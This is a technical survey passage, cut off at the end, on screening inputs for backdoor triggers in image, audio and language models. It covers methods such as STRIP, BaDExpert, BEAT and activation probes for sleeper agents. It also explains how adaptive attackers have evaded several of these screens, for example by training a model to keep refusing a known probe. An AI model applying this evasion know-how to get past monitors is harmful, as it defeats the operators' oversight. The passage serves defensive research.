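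The owner can set the threshold without any examples of triggers. Gao and colleagues measure the entropy of clean images, assume that it follows a normal distribution, and choose a false alarm rate, the share of clean inputs that the screen flags. For CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, the clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a 1% false alarm rate gives a threshold of

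0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27

The published threshold is 0.28, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding. The normal distribution works poorly for very low false alarm rates. For handwritten digits, a rate of 0.05% gives a negative threshold, and since entropy cannot be negative, the screen would flag nothing. An owner with plenty of clean images can avoid this problem by setting the threshold from the lowest entropies measured on them.

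Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, with *N* = 100. The miss rate is the share of triggered inputs that the screen lets through:

| Images and trigger | Miss rate at 2% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small square | 1.1% | 1.85% | Not tested |
| Digits, heart shape | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
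| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, small trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper, a 1% false alarm rate always keeps the miss rate below 1%, but the miss rate for the square trigger on digits is 1.85%. The paper's summary figure of 0.46% matches the average miss rate for the four triggers tested on digits and CIFAR-10. Each test used 2,000 triggered images, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.15%.

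The screen also detected a CIFAR-10 trigger that was 90% transparent, missing 0.1% of triggered images at a 0.5% false alarm rate. It still worked when ten triggers each led to a different label, which makes Neural Cleanse unreliable.

Using fewer blends makes the screen faster. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough to separate every clean image from every triggered one. They added 6.125 milliseconds to the model's usual 4.63, so an answer took about 2.3 times as long when the steps ran in sequence, though the delay would hardly matter at the gate. To choose the number of blends, *N*, without triggered examples, the owner can increase it until the standard deviation of the entropies of clean images stops changing much.

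Adaptive attackers have matched the entropy distributions of clean and triggered inputs, both in Gao and colleagues' own test and in a later attack by Costales and colleagues. In Gao and colleagues' test, the clean images had an entropy above 3, when about 1 was normal for that dataset. An owner could notice this while setting the threshold, so the clean distribution is worth checking before relying on the screen.

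### Brightening the image

STRIP needs the model's probabilities, which many services do not return. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses only the predicted label. It multiplies every pixel value in the image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps the results at full brightness, and runs the model on the five copies. The scaled prediction consistency is the share of copies that keep the original label, so four out of five gives a score of 0.8. A high score suggests that a trigger is determining the label, because brightening destroys most of the detail in a photograph. At a factor of 11, for example, any pixel value above about 9% of the maximum becomes fully bright.

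Guo and colleagues also prove that triggered inputs keep their label when scaled, but they treat the network as a much simpler kind of model and assume almost as many poisoned training examples as clean ones. Few attackers would poison that heavily, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

AUROC here measures how well a screen tells triggered inputs from clean ones, and guessing scores 50%. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP averaged 92.8% and STRIP averaged 75.8%. The two screens performed about equally well on patch triggers. Most of the difference came from two other triggers, one that slightly warps the whole image and one that adds a different faint pattern to every image. STRIP did no better than guessing on these, while SCALE-UP scored 91.8% and 94.5%. SCALE-UP also scored 96.9% on a trigger that changes position and appearance, as a pair of glasses would.

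Images of some classes keep their label when brightened, even if they are clean. A second version of the screen uses about 100 clean images per class to correct for this, but it raised the average only to 93.3%. When the model processed all the copies in one batch, screening added about 5% to the running time.

SCALE-UP did less well in a later comparison in *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which used a threshold of 0.5 and counted every flagged clean image as an error. On a CIFAR-10 model without a backdoor, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 77.0% because the screen flagged about 18% of the images the model had classified correctly. On traffic signs it flagged about 37%. Even the lower rate would stop about 18,000 people a day at the gate. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the basic version uses five copies and so has only six possible scores, which prevents the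 owner from tuning the threshold finely.

An attacker who planned for SCALE-UP's scaling test reduced its AUROC to 46.7%, slightly worse than guessing. However, this made the backdoor fragile to noise. Adding a little random noise to the input sharply lowered that attack's success rate but had only a minor effect on an ordinary backdoor. Adding noise takes little compute, so an owner who relies on SCALE-UP could use both defenses.

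### Finding the region that decides the label

A third approach is to cut out the suspicious part of an image and test it on other images. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, use Grad-CAM, a technique that reads a network's final layers to map which areas of an image push it towards a given label. The screen works as follows:

1. Record the model's label for the whole image, then run the model on separate segments to find two other labels that the image might support.
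2. Map the area behind the main label. Make further versions of this map that leave out any area also supporting one of the other labels, so that a trigger stands apart from the real object.
3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many now receive the main label.
4. Paste random noise of the same shape instead and record the model's confidence. This reveals whether the region changed the labels only by covering up the objects.
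5. Compare the two measurements with those from clean images and flag the input if they are unusual.

On a backdoored face-recognition model, SentiNet detected 365 of 368 successful attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. On a road-sign detector whose backdoor trigger was a yellow flower, it detected 85% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13.1% of clean images. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the road-sign detector's coarser saliency maps.

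SentiNet's evaluation also included two videos of a banana, one with a printed adversarial patch beside it and one without. The patch worked on an untampered model, but SentiNet tests a region's effect in the same way whether or not the model has a backdoor. It detected the patch in 93.7% of the frames that contained it and raised a false alarm in 9.8% of the frames without it. A majority vote over every ten frames gave the right result for both videos. The gate's camera could also take several pictures of each person, although a vote helps less if the screening makes the same mistake in every picture.

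SentiNet took about 2.5 seconds per image on the hardware of the time, most of it spent finding segments. At that speed, 100,000 attempts a day would occupy three such processors full time, and the morning rush would need more. It is also unclear how well SentiNet would detect reading glasses. The face-recognition trigger was a square in the corner of the picture, well away from the face, but glasses cover the area that identifies the wearer, so Step 2 might remove part of them.

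Large triggers are a known weakness, because a large region covers most of the image it is pasted onto. Chou and colleagues also found that trying to make an adversarial patch less visible to Grad-CAM made the patch less effective. Costales and colleagues argue that an attacker who can change the model could manipulate Grad-CAM as easily as entropy, but they demonstrated only the attack on STRIP.

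TRIM, a newer method from *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), both tests and repairs the image, and needs only labels from the classifier. It divides the image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model, then paints over one region at a time with plausible content and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, TRIM treats the region as suspicious. It then paints over all the suspicious regions at once and returns the classifier's label for the repaired image. An earlier screen called Februus also removed patches by painting over them, according to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025).

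At the gate, a successful repair would let the system recognise the person behind the glasses without anyone having to handle an alarm. TRIM lowered the attack success rate to 1.16% in its best result. It skips large regions because removing the main object would also change the label of a clean image. If an image contains two triggers, TRIM can miss the weaker one, since painting over it alone may not change the label. To save time, TRIM also stores its results for regions it has checked, so an early mistake could carry over to later images.

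### Comparing the model with a copy that keeps only the backdoor

BaDExpert looks for the backdoor's effect inside the model, so it does not depend on assumptions about what the trigger looks like. The owner copies the model and briefly fine-tunes the copy on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. Xie and colleagues found that with a low learning rate, which keeps each training step small, the copy loses much of its ability to do its normal task but keeps the backdoor. A high learning rate erases both. They call the copy trained at the low rate the backdoor expert.

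If the expert agrees with the deployed model about an input, a trigger is the likely reason, because the expert has lost much of its ability to recognise ordinary images. Xie and colleagues add another copy, fine-tuned on correctly labelled images, which keeps the normal behaviour and weakens the backdoor. When the deployed model gives an input the label *ỹ*, the screen computes

score = (probability of *ỹ* in the correctly tuned copy) / (probability of *ỹ* in the backdoor expert)

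and flags the input if the score is low. Suppose the deployed model recognises a photograph as the chief executive. If the person is a contractor wearing the trigger glasses, the correctly tuned copy might give that label 5% and the expert 90%, for a score of about 0.06. If it really is the chief executive, the figures might be 90% and 2%, for a score of 45. In practice Xie and colleagues adjust the formula, because neither copy's probabilities are perfectly reliable.

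Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 99.0% and the lowest 96.1%. At a 1% false alarm rate, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 5.1%. Results were weaker for some attacks. One, which generates a different trigger for each image, still succeeded 16.3% of the time, although the AUROC for detecting it was 99.1%. An owner therefore needs to know the miss rate at a chosen false alarm rate.

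The screen needs access to the weights and, in these tests, 2,000 clean images. The AUROC against one attack fell to about 95% with 400 images and about 90% with 200. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Xie and colleagues used about 6,000 clean images, or six per class, and brought every attack's success rate below 5%. At the same ratio, a gate with 1,283 employees would need about 7,700 photographs. Screening each input takes two extra model calls, and the owner has to make new copies whenever the model changes.

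An owner who has already tried to repair the model can use the repaired version in place of the correctly tuned copy. With models repaired by Neural Cleanse, adding the expert raised the average AUROC from 88.6% to 98.7%. A poor repair can still weaken detection. With models repaired by pruning, the average was 96.3%, but the AUROC for one attack was only 66.6%.

Xie and colleagues also designed a trigger to avoid activating the expert. It lowered BaDExpert's AUROC to 87.0%, but it worked only 73.5% of the time even without screening. BaDExpert is therefore more resistant than STRIP or SCALE-UP to the adaptive attacks tried so far, though Xie and colleagues point out that it offers no guarantee.

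### Following the input through the layers

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which produces internal values called activations. In most layers, the activations for a photograph of the chief executive should resemble those for other photographs of the chief executive. The activations for a contractor wearing the trigger glasses may resemble those for other contractors in the early layers and move towards those for the chief executive only in the later layers.

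TED, short for topological evolution dynamics, turns this idea into a measurement. As *TED-LaST* (2025) explains, the screen compares the input with a set of clean reference images at every layer and sorts them by distance. It then notes the rank of the nearest image that has the input's predicted label:

TED(*x*) = [*K*₁(*x*), *K*₂(*x*), …, *K*ₙ(*x*)]

Here *K*₁ is the rank in the first layer and *K*ₙ is the rank in layer *n*. A genuine photograph might give the ranks 3, 1, 1, 1, and a triggered one 40, 25, 6, 1. The screen flags inputs whose sequence of ranks is unusual. Because it uses ranks, it is not affected by differences in the scale of distances between layers.

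The owner needs clean reference images of each class and access to the model's activations. The screen can reuse the activations from the model's normal run, so it needs no extra calls to the model, but it must search for neighbours at every layer. A gate may have only a few photographs of each employee, which leaves few possible neighbours for the predicted label.

*TED++* (2025) presents a version of TED that needs fewer clean images and less computation. Its AUROC was 16.5% higher than TED's on CIFAR-10 and 5.6% higher on traffic signs. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it detected every attack tested, while the original TED failed. A good result on small images is therefore weak evidence that a defense will work on a model with more classes. Adaptive attackers have also targeted TED, and *TED-LaST* is a response to them.

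### Screening audio

An audio trigger can be a tone or background noise added to speech, or a change to the whole recording, such as the echo of a particular room or an emotional way of speaking. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a screen for both types that uses only the model's predicted labels.

Much like STRIP, the screen first mixes the recording with other people's speech, using five random recordings at each of three mixing levels. A tone added as a trigger tends to survive the mixing, so the label changes less often than usual. The screen then applies 11 mild distortions, such as noise, a different room echo, filtering and a change of speed. Ordinary speech should keep its label, but a trigger that depends on precise acoustics may stop working, so the label changes more often than usual.

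For each group of changes, a detector trained only on clean recordings produces an anomaly score. STEP combines the two scores with a weight β on the mixing score:

β = (1/σ²(mixing)) / (1/σ²(distortion) + 1/σ²(mixing))

Here σ² is the variance of a score on clean recordings, so the score with the lower variance gets more weight. If the variances are 0.01 for mixing and 0.03 for distortion, β is 0.75. The screen makes 26 extra model calls per recording, which can run in batches.

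On a model that recognises 251 speakers, STEP averaged an AUROC of 97.9% and an equal error rate (where the false alarm and miss rates are the same) of 4.5% across seven attacks. STRIP reached an AUROC of 90.4% and an equal error rate of 13.5%. STRIP was nearly perfect on added tones but scored only about 76% on room echo and emotional speech. On these two triggers, STEP's mixing test alone scored 57–58% and its distortion test alone about 94%. On an added tone, the mixing test scored 99.8% and the distortion test 89.5%.

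Screening methods designed for images can fail on audio. SCALE-UP scored 50% because audio models routinely adjust each recording to a standard volume, which cancels the scaling the method relies on. It scored above 98% on a speaker-verification system without this step. Owners should therefore check how a model prepares its inputs before choosing a screening method.

TeCo, which tests images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, had an average AUROC of 22.8% on audio. A score so far below 50% means it mostly rated clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues treat unusually stable predictions as TeCo's sign of a triggered input, while *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* describes TeCo as looking for inconsistent predictions. This difference may explain part of the result. Reversing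 the score would have helped with six of the seven attacks but ruined detection of the other, an ultrasonic tone.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and captured them on three phones. STEP detected every recording in which the attack still worked. The equal error rate was 1.2% in the speaker-verification test, where the system only confirms a claimed identity, much like a gate that checks a face against a badge. Equal error rates were higher, at 10.6% and 11.7%, when both the task and the type of network changed.

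In the main experiments, 20% of the training recordings were poisoned, far more than many attacks need, so it is unclear how well STEP would detect a backdoor planted with fewer poisoned recordings. Nobody has yet tested STEP against an adaptive attacker. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that a trigger strong enough to survive the distortions would tend to stand out in the mixing test, which is plausible but has not been shown.

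### Triggers that do not dominate the input

STRIP, SCALE-UP and SentiNet all use the same fact about simple backdoors, that the trigger decides the label whatever else the input contains. Xie and colleagues compared several screens on CIFAR-10 using the same backdoored models, and the AUROC depended heavily on the trigger:

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | BaDExpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.1% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
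| Faint picture blended over the image | 47.1% | 80.9% | 99.2% |
| Faint signal across the image | 40.3% | 69.6% | 99.8% |
| Different hidden pattern in each image | 68.1% | 71.6% | 96.1% |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 49.8% | 66.3% | 99.7% |

The comparison comes from Xie and colleagues, who developed BaDExpert, so independent tests should carry more weight. It also conflicts with earlier results. Guo and colleagues reported 91.8% for SCALE-UP on warped images, but they had poisoned enough data to push every attack above 98% success, and a trigger learned from less poisoned data may dominate the image less. Gao and colleagues reported that STRIP had no misses with a Hello Kitty picture at 30% opacity, whereas Xie and colleagues used the same kind of picture at 20% opacity and poisoned only 0.3% of the training data.

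**Source-specific triggers**, which Neural Cleanse's standard search also misses, are a more serious problem for the gate. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that succeeded on 98.2% of images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes but on less than 20% of images from the other three. Blending a triggered image with one from another class can weaken the features that the backdoor also requires, so the label changes much as it would for a clean image. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed somewhat, but an owner would need examples of triggered images to use that difference. Gao and colleagues list source-specific triggers as an unsolved problem for both STRIP and SentiNet.

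BaDExpert may do better. It scored 95.5% when the attacker's target label depended on the image's true class, which also ties the backdoor to the image's content. That is encouraging, but the gate's owner should test BaDExpert against a backdoor that works for only one person.

**Semantic triggers** are meaningful features of the input, such as an angry voice or a hat. Clean inputs can contain the same features, so a screen that catches the attacker may also stop honest users. For example, if the model has learned to rely on the chief executive's glasses, the screen could flag every employee with a similar pair. BaDExpert's AUROC was 92.3% for triggers that a model had learned from unpoisoned data, below its usual 99%.

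Attackers sometimes give up reliability to evade a screen. The backdoor that evaded SCALE-UP failed when the owner added noise, and the trigger designed against BaDExpert worked less often. But the attack on STRIP in Gao and colleagues' own test still succeeded 99.95% of the time, so an owner cannot assume that evading a screen makes an attack less reliable.

Most of these screens also depend on clean reference inputs. At the gate, the employee who poisoned the training photographs might also supply the reference set, and could include triggered images in it so that later triggered inputs look normal. Someone else should take the reference photographs, ideally with the gate's own camera, so that they match the lighting and angle of real inputs.

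| Screen | Access needed | Extra model calls per input | Main assumption | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Label probabilities; clean images | 10–100 | The trigger still decides the label after blending | Source-specific, warping and some faint triggers; matched entropies |
| SCALE-UP | Labels; clean images optional | 5 | The trigger still decides the label after brightening | Models that normalise each input; many false alarms in a later test; attackers who plan for scaling |
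| SentiNet | Gradients and final-layer activations; 100 clean images | At least 200 | The trigger is a small region that also works on other images | Large and source-specific triggers |
| TRIM | Labels | One per region tested, plus one for the repaired image | Painting over the trigger changes the label | Triggers in large regions; a weaker second trigger |
| BaDExpert | Weights; a few thousand clean labelled images | 2, on altered copies | The backdoor survives when the model forgets its normal task | Triggers designed to avoid the expert; too few clean images |
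| TED | Activations; clean images of each class | None, but a neighbour search at every layer | Triggered inputs reach their label by an unusual path | Adaptive attacks; Tiny ImageNet |
| STEP (audio) | Labels; clean recordings | 26 | The trigger survives mixing or breaks under mild distortion | More errors on other tasks and networks; untested against adaptive attackers |

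## Screening the prompts and answers of language models

The image and audio screens work because a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, which a language model does not have. Two harmless answers to the same question can share hardly any words, so a change in wording after a small change to the prompt is weak evidence of a backdoor.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, tried a STRIP-style test on a chat model whose backdoor made it obey harmful requests. They added an unrelated question about flying a kite to each prompt and measured how much this shifted the probabilities for the first word of the model's answer. The scores for prompts with and without the trigger overlapped heavily. Unlike a backdoored classifier, which gives one fixed label when the trigger is present, this model gave answers that still depended on the rest of the prompt.

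The trigger may also have no fixed form. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tests one attack triggered by a Shakespearean quotation and another triggered by any question that involves a chosen topic. Deleting a few words from a question does not remove its topic, and a date trigger like the one in the Lazarus example is even harder to screen out.

The coding agent adds another difficulty, because a single task can take dozens of model calls. If a screen flags 5% of clean inputs and its errors are independent, a task with 50 calls has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Keeping that chance to 5% per task would require a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per call. Most published results use a 5% rate, and a few hundred clean test prompts are too few to measure a rate of 0.1%.

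### Removing words that do not fit

ONION, developed by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, examines only the input text. Many text triggers are rare words such as "cf" or "mn" that make no sense in the sentence. ONION uses a small language model, GPT-2, to compute the sentence's perplexity *p*₀, then removes one word at a time and computes the perplexity *p*ᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word *i* is

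*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ

Suppose a sentence has a perplexity of 400. If removing "mn" lowers it to 150, the score for "mn" is 250. If removing an ordinary word raises the perplexity to 420, that word scores −20. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the model. In one film review, it deleted the trigger "mn" and, by mistake, the word "screen".

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on two small text classifiers, using film reviews, tweets and news articles. Across five attacks, it lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. In one test with a rare-word trigger, ONION removed the trigger from 76% of the triggered reviews. The attack still succeeded on 18% of those reviews and on all the reviews that kept the trigger, for an overall success rate of 38%. ONION also removed at least one word from about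 29% of clean reviews.

A whole-sentence trigger is harder to remove, because deleting one word from a fluent sentence rarely makes it more fluent. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, the attack on the larger classifier still succeeded on about 76% of film reviews. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) found the same pattern in a modern 7-billion-parameter model. At a 5% false alarm rate, ONION left attack success at 49% for rare words, 93% for a short inserted sentence and 100% for a sentence written to sound natural.

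ONION would probably work poorly for the coding agent. Source code is full of unusual names, file paths and hashes that a model like GPT-2 would score as out of place, and deleting one of them can break the program. At most, the owner could use the scores to flag prose, such as a bug report with a stray nonsense word.

### Adding a request that the model should refuse

Many backdoors make a language model carry out harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger, even though the model refuses such requests in every safety test. Yi and colleagues developed BEAT, a screen that uses these refusals to detect triggers. It appends the incoming text to a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, such as one for a program to break into a government database. The model will usually still refuse if the text is an ordinary question or even a second harmful request, but it becomes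 much more likely to comply with the probe if the text contains the trigger.

BEAT samples *K* answers to the probe alone and *K* answers to the probe with the input added, keeping only the first ten tokens of each, since a refusal normally comes at the start. A small text-encoding model turns each opening into a vector. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of openings, which is the lowest average distance at which the openings in one set can be matched with those in the other:

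*D* = min Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ · *d*(*Y*ᵢ, *Y*′ⱼ)

Here *d* is the cosine distance between two vectors, which is small when the openings they represent have similar meanings, and *f*ᵢⱼ is the share of opening *Y*ᵢ matched with opening *Y*′ⱼ. The shares for each opening must add up to 1/*K*. BEAT flags the input if *D* exceeds a threshold.

Suppose *K* is 10 and the model refuses the probe all ten times. Two refusals are 0.05 apart, and a refusal and a helpful answer are 0.9 apart. If adding a clean prompt makes one of the ten answers helpful, the score is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.14. If adding a triggered prompt makes eight helpful, the score is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.73.

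Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo with three kinds of trigger, and on five more backdoored models based on Llama-2-7b. The average AUROC was 99.6%, and at a 5% false alarm rate BEAT detected every triggered prompt. When they set the threshold from clean prompts alone, as an operator would, BEAT wrongly flagged 5–8% of other clean prompts and detected 99–100% of triggered ones. The operator can store the model's answers to the probe alone, so checking each input only requires generating the short openings of ten answers. Generating all ten together took 0.67 seconds on the Llama model.

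An attacker who knows the exact probe can train the model to keep refusing it. This lowered the AUROC to 43%, so the operator should keep the probes secret and change them often. Another attack taught the model to begin with a refusal and then comply. It lowered the AUROC to 47%, but sampling 50 tokens instead of 10 restored it to 96%. A third attack trained the model to change its answers as little as possible after the trigger. It lowered the AUROC to 80% but worked only 15% of the time.

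BEAT's main weakness is that it can detect only backdoors that affect refusals. It cannot detect a backdoor in a model that never refuses, and it may miss one that makes a model label a bad review as good, since such a backdoor need not change what the model refuses.

Yi and colleagues argue that other kinds of backdoor matter less, because a wrong answer harms at most the user who supplied the trigger. That may be true of a chatbot, but it is false for the coding agent, because a stranger can put the trigger in a web page and harm the company. BEAT could miss a backdoor that runs a command when the agent reads a certain phrase, since the backdoor might never affect how the agent answers the probe. BEAT would also miss a date trigger if the date appeared in both sets of prompts, because the answers to both would change together.

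### Comparing an answer with the reasoning behind it

A backdoor can act as a shortcut from the trigger to an answer that the model's reasoning doesn't support. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a check for customers who can only send and receive text. The customer asks the question as usual, then asks it again with a worked example that shows the model how to consider each option before choosing. The check raises an alarm if the two answers differ, or if the reasoning contradicts the original answer or mentions a trigger or a special rule.

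In one test, the backdoor made the model choose option C whenever the question contained "cf". One question with this trigger asked what someone could estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The model's reasoning pointed to distance, option D, but the model still answered C.

On GPT-4, the check detected 86–95% of triggered multiple-choice questions. The false alarm rate was 3% for school science, 16% for common-sense questions, 19% for general knowledge and 57% for algebra. A model often changes its answer to an algebra problem once it works through the steps, and the check cannot distinguish this correction from an attack. Detection on GPT-4 fell to 68% when the trigger was an inserted sentence or a writing style.

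Li, Mao and colleagues tested Chain-of-Scrutiny only on backdoors planted through instructions in the prompt, as a dishonest company reselling access to a model could do. Liu and Zou tested an adapted version on two 7-billion-parameter models backdoored through poisoned fine-tuning data. In 36 of 40 combinations of model, task and attack, the attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time. Either the planting method or the smaller models' weaker reasoning could explain the difference in results. This is a reason not to rely on Chain-of-Scrutiny for a downloaded model of this size.

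**Explanations that ignore the input.** Liu and Zou designed their own check for language models that sort text into categories, for example to moderate comments or route bug reports. It asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary of its reason, then measures how closely the summary matches the input. They call the score Groundedness Drift:

*D*(*x*) = 1 − max{*G*(words), *G*(clause)}

*G*(words) is the share of meaningful words in the summary that also appear in the input. *G*(clause) is the summary's highest similarity to any clause of the input, with rarer words counting for more. Suppose a review calls a film "god awful" and contains a trigger that forces a positive label. If the model justifies the label with a summary that praises a charming story, the summary shares nothing with the review and scores 1. Without the trigger, a summary that calls the film "god awful" would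 score close to 0.

The operator sets a separate threshold for each label from 256 clean examples. Across five tasks and four kinds of attack on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%. Attack success fell from about 99% or more to below 2% in 37 of the 40 combinations. The other three all involved the Qwen model classifying news articles, and in the worst of them half the attacks succeeded. The check needs only one model call, and the operator may need the label anyway.

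These attackers had poisoned only the labels. When Liu and Zou also trained the model to write plausible explanations for the false label, 69–92% of attacks on news articles succeeded even at a 10% false alarm rate. They then added a second stage, in which the model supplies exact quotations from the input. The defense checks whether the model gives the same label to the quotations alone, to the text without them, and to separate parts of the text. This took up to 12 calls per input and still let 46–63% of attacks succeed. The second stage relies on the compromised model to check itself, and the exact quotation it supplies can be the trigger sentence.

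### Finding answers that the prompt has forced

An attacker can also put both the trigger and the instructions for responding to it in the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) designed STAR for such attacks. It examines how strongly the prompt pushed the model towards its reasoning. Malicious reasoning can read fluently even if the model would almost never produce it without the attacker's instructions.

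For each token *r*ₜ of the reasoning, STAR takes two probabilities from the same model. *Q*ₜ is the token's probability given the full prompt and the reasoning so far. *P*ₜ is its probability given only the reasoning so far. The evidence from that token is

*s*ₜ = log *Q*ₜ − log *P*ₜ

An ordinary prompt also makes some tokens much more likely, such as the names and numbers in a question. STAR therefore adds up the evidence in a way that responds to a sustained push:

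*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *k*)

STAR subtracts a constant *k*, set to 2, from the total at each token, so the total can fall back towards zero after an isolated jump. It starts the total after the first ten tokens and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 8.5. If three successive tokens have evidence of 5, 6 and 4, the total rises from 0 to 3, 7 and 9, and the third token triggers the alarm.

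Park and colleagues tested three prompt-based attacks on arithmetic, common-sense and letter puzzles. On two models with 8 billion parameters, STAR detected at least 98.9% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Results for larger models were mixed, although Park and colleagues describe the method as stable across model sizes. On Llama3.3 with 70 billion parameters, detection fell to 41% in one test, and Chain-of-Scrutiny detected more attacks than STAR in 9 of 15 tests. STAR was much faster because it needs only one extra pass over the finished answer. On arithmetic problems with the smaller Llama model, it took 0.21 seconds, compared with 1.15 for Chain-of-Scrutiny and 8.95 for ONION.

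They also tried to evade STAR by distorting the reasoning from its first words, before the sum starts. This usually made the attack less successful, and they conclude that this trade-off is unavoidable. But in one of their tests, on a 32-billion-parameter model answering common-sense questions that take several steps, the attack became slightly more successful and STAR detected only 25% of attempts.

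STAR might work against the chat-template backdoor that Fogel and colleagues built, which also leaves the weights unchanged, but nobody appears to have tested this. The operator would have to compute *P*ₜ without the template, or the hidden instructions would raise both probabilities. False alarms could be a problem for the coding agent, because correct code contains many names that only the prompt could have supplied. Park and colleagues also expect STAR to work on backdoors in the weights, but have not tested it on them.

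### Reading the model's activations

The model's host can read its activations while it runs. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these activations, using fixed weights, and a high sum means the model is probably about to misbehave. (In BEAT, "probe" instead refers to a harmful request.) The probe takes far less computation than running the model and does not depend on what the trigger looks like.

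In 2024, Anthropic trained probes for its sleeper agents on examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, and the probes had AUROC scores above 99%. The examples were pairs of short exchanges in which someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and it answers yes in one and no in the other. The probes performed well across several base models and triggers. A comment on the LessWrong version of the post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, cites similar results from Mallen and colleagues, who trained models to give false answers after a trigger word.

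It is unclear whether such probes would work on a real attacker's model. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the probes may have succeeded because the sleeper agents were too simple a test. Another LessWrong page, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, mentions a later paper which found that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception. This objection does not apply directly to backdoors, which are intended, but a model that learned from poisoned web pages to prefer an insecure function may have no internal sign of doing something dangerous. An attacker who controls the training could also try to remove the signal the probes read.

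Even an AUROC of 99% may be too low for an agent. If the scores for clean and triggered inputs followed two normal distributions with the same spread, a probe with that AUROC would detect only about 58% of triggered inputs at a 0.1% false alarm rate.

### Which methods each operator can use

A customer who uses the model through an online service may see only text, which rules out activation probes and usually STAR. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and Park and colleagues think this partial information might be enough for STAR. The coding agent's owner hosts an open-weight model and can use everything in the table.

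| Method | Access needed | Extra work per input | Backdoors it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | The prompt and a separate small language model | One perplexity calculation per word | Triggers made of out-of-place words |
| BEAT | Text in and out | Ten short openings | Backdoors that switch off refusals |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Text in and out | A second answer with reasoning, and a consistency check | Instructions hidden in the prompt, on capable models |
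| Groundedness Drift | Text in and out; 256 clean examples | A one-sentence summary | False labels with careless explanations |
| STAR | Token probabilities | One pass over the finished answer | Triggers and instructions supplied in the prompt |
| Linear probe | Activations | A weighted sum | Behaviour that the model represents as dangerous |

BEAT sends a harmful request with every input, which may break the provider's rules, so a customer should ask the provider for permission first. An agent's owner should run the screening call without any tools, because a triggered model might try to carry out the harmful request.

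Each of these methods examines one call at a time, but an agent may read half of a trigger in one file and the other half in another. The screen should therefore receive the same accumulated text as the model. Screening then slows as the text grows over the course of the task.

### Checking the answer instead of the prompt

A defender can check a model's answers without guessing which trigger the attacker chose, as long as they know what a bad answer looks like. A simple check of the output will catch a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish, switch from English to German, or, in a coding agent, try to send files to an unknown server. The check should cover the whole answer, because a backdoored model can begin by refusing and then comply a few sentences later. For an agent, the check also has to finish before the agent acts.

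Answer checks are much weaker when a harmful answer looks ordinary. The flaws that sleeper agents insert into code can resemble honest mistakes, so a reviewer may miss them or fix them without suspecting a backdoor. Biased recommendations are even harder to catch. One attack in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* makes a model work chosen content into its answers without any trigger. Each answer could pass review, and the bias might show only when someone compares hundreds of them.

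The owner can compare the suspect model with another model. Park and colleagues describe CleanGen, which does this with a clean reference model. A model from a different publisher is unlikely to share a backdoor that the first publisher planted, but both models could have learned from the same poisoned web pages. Comparison works best when there is only one right answer, such as the category of a bug report. Two correct programs can differ in almost every line, so the owner has to test what generated code does.

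## Setting alarm thresholds and handling flagged inputs

A screen with a low false alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms, because almost every live input is clean. The operator therefore has to set the threshold based on traffic volume and the time staff have for reviews, and decide in advance what to do with a flagged input.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10 of the entry gate's 100,000 daily attempts carry a trigger, and its screen has a false alarm rate and a miss rate of 1% each. The screen flags about 1,000 clean attempts and 10 triggered ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. In general, the share of real alarms is

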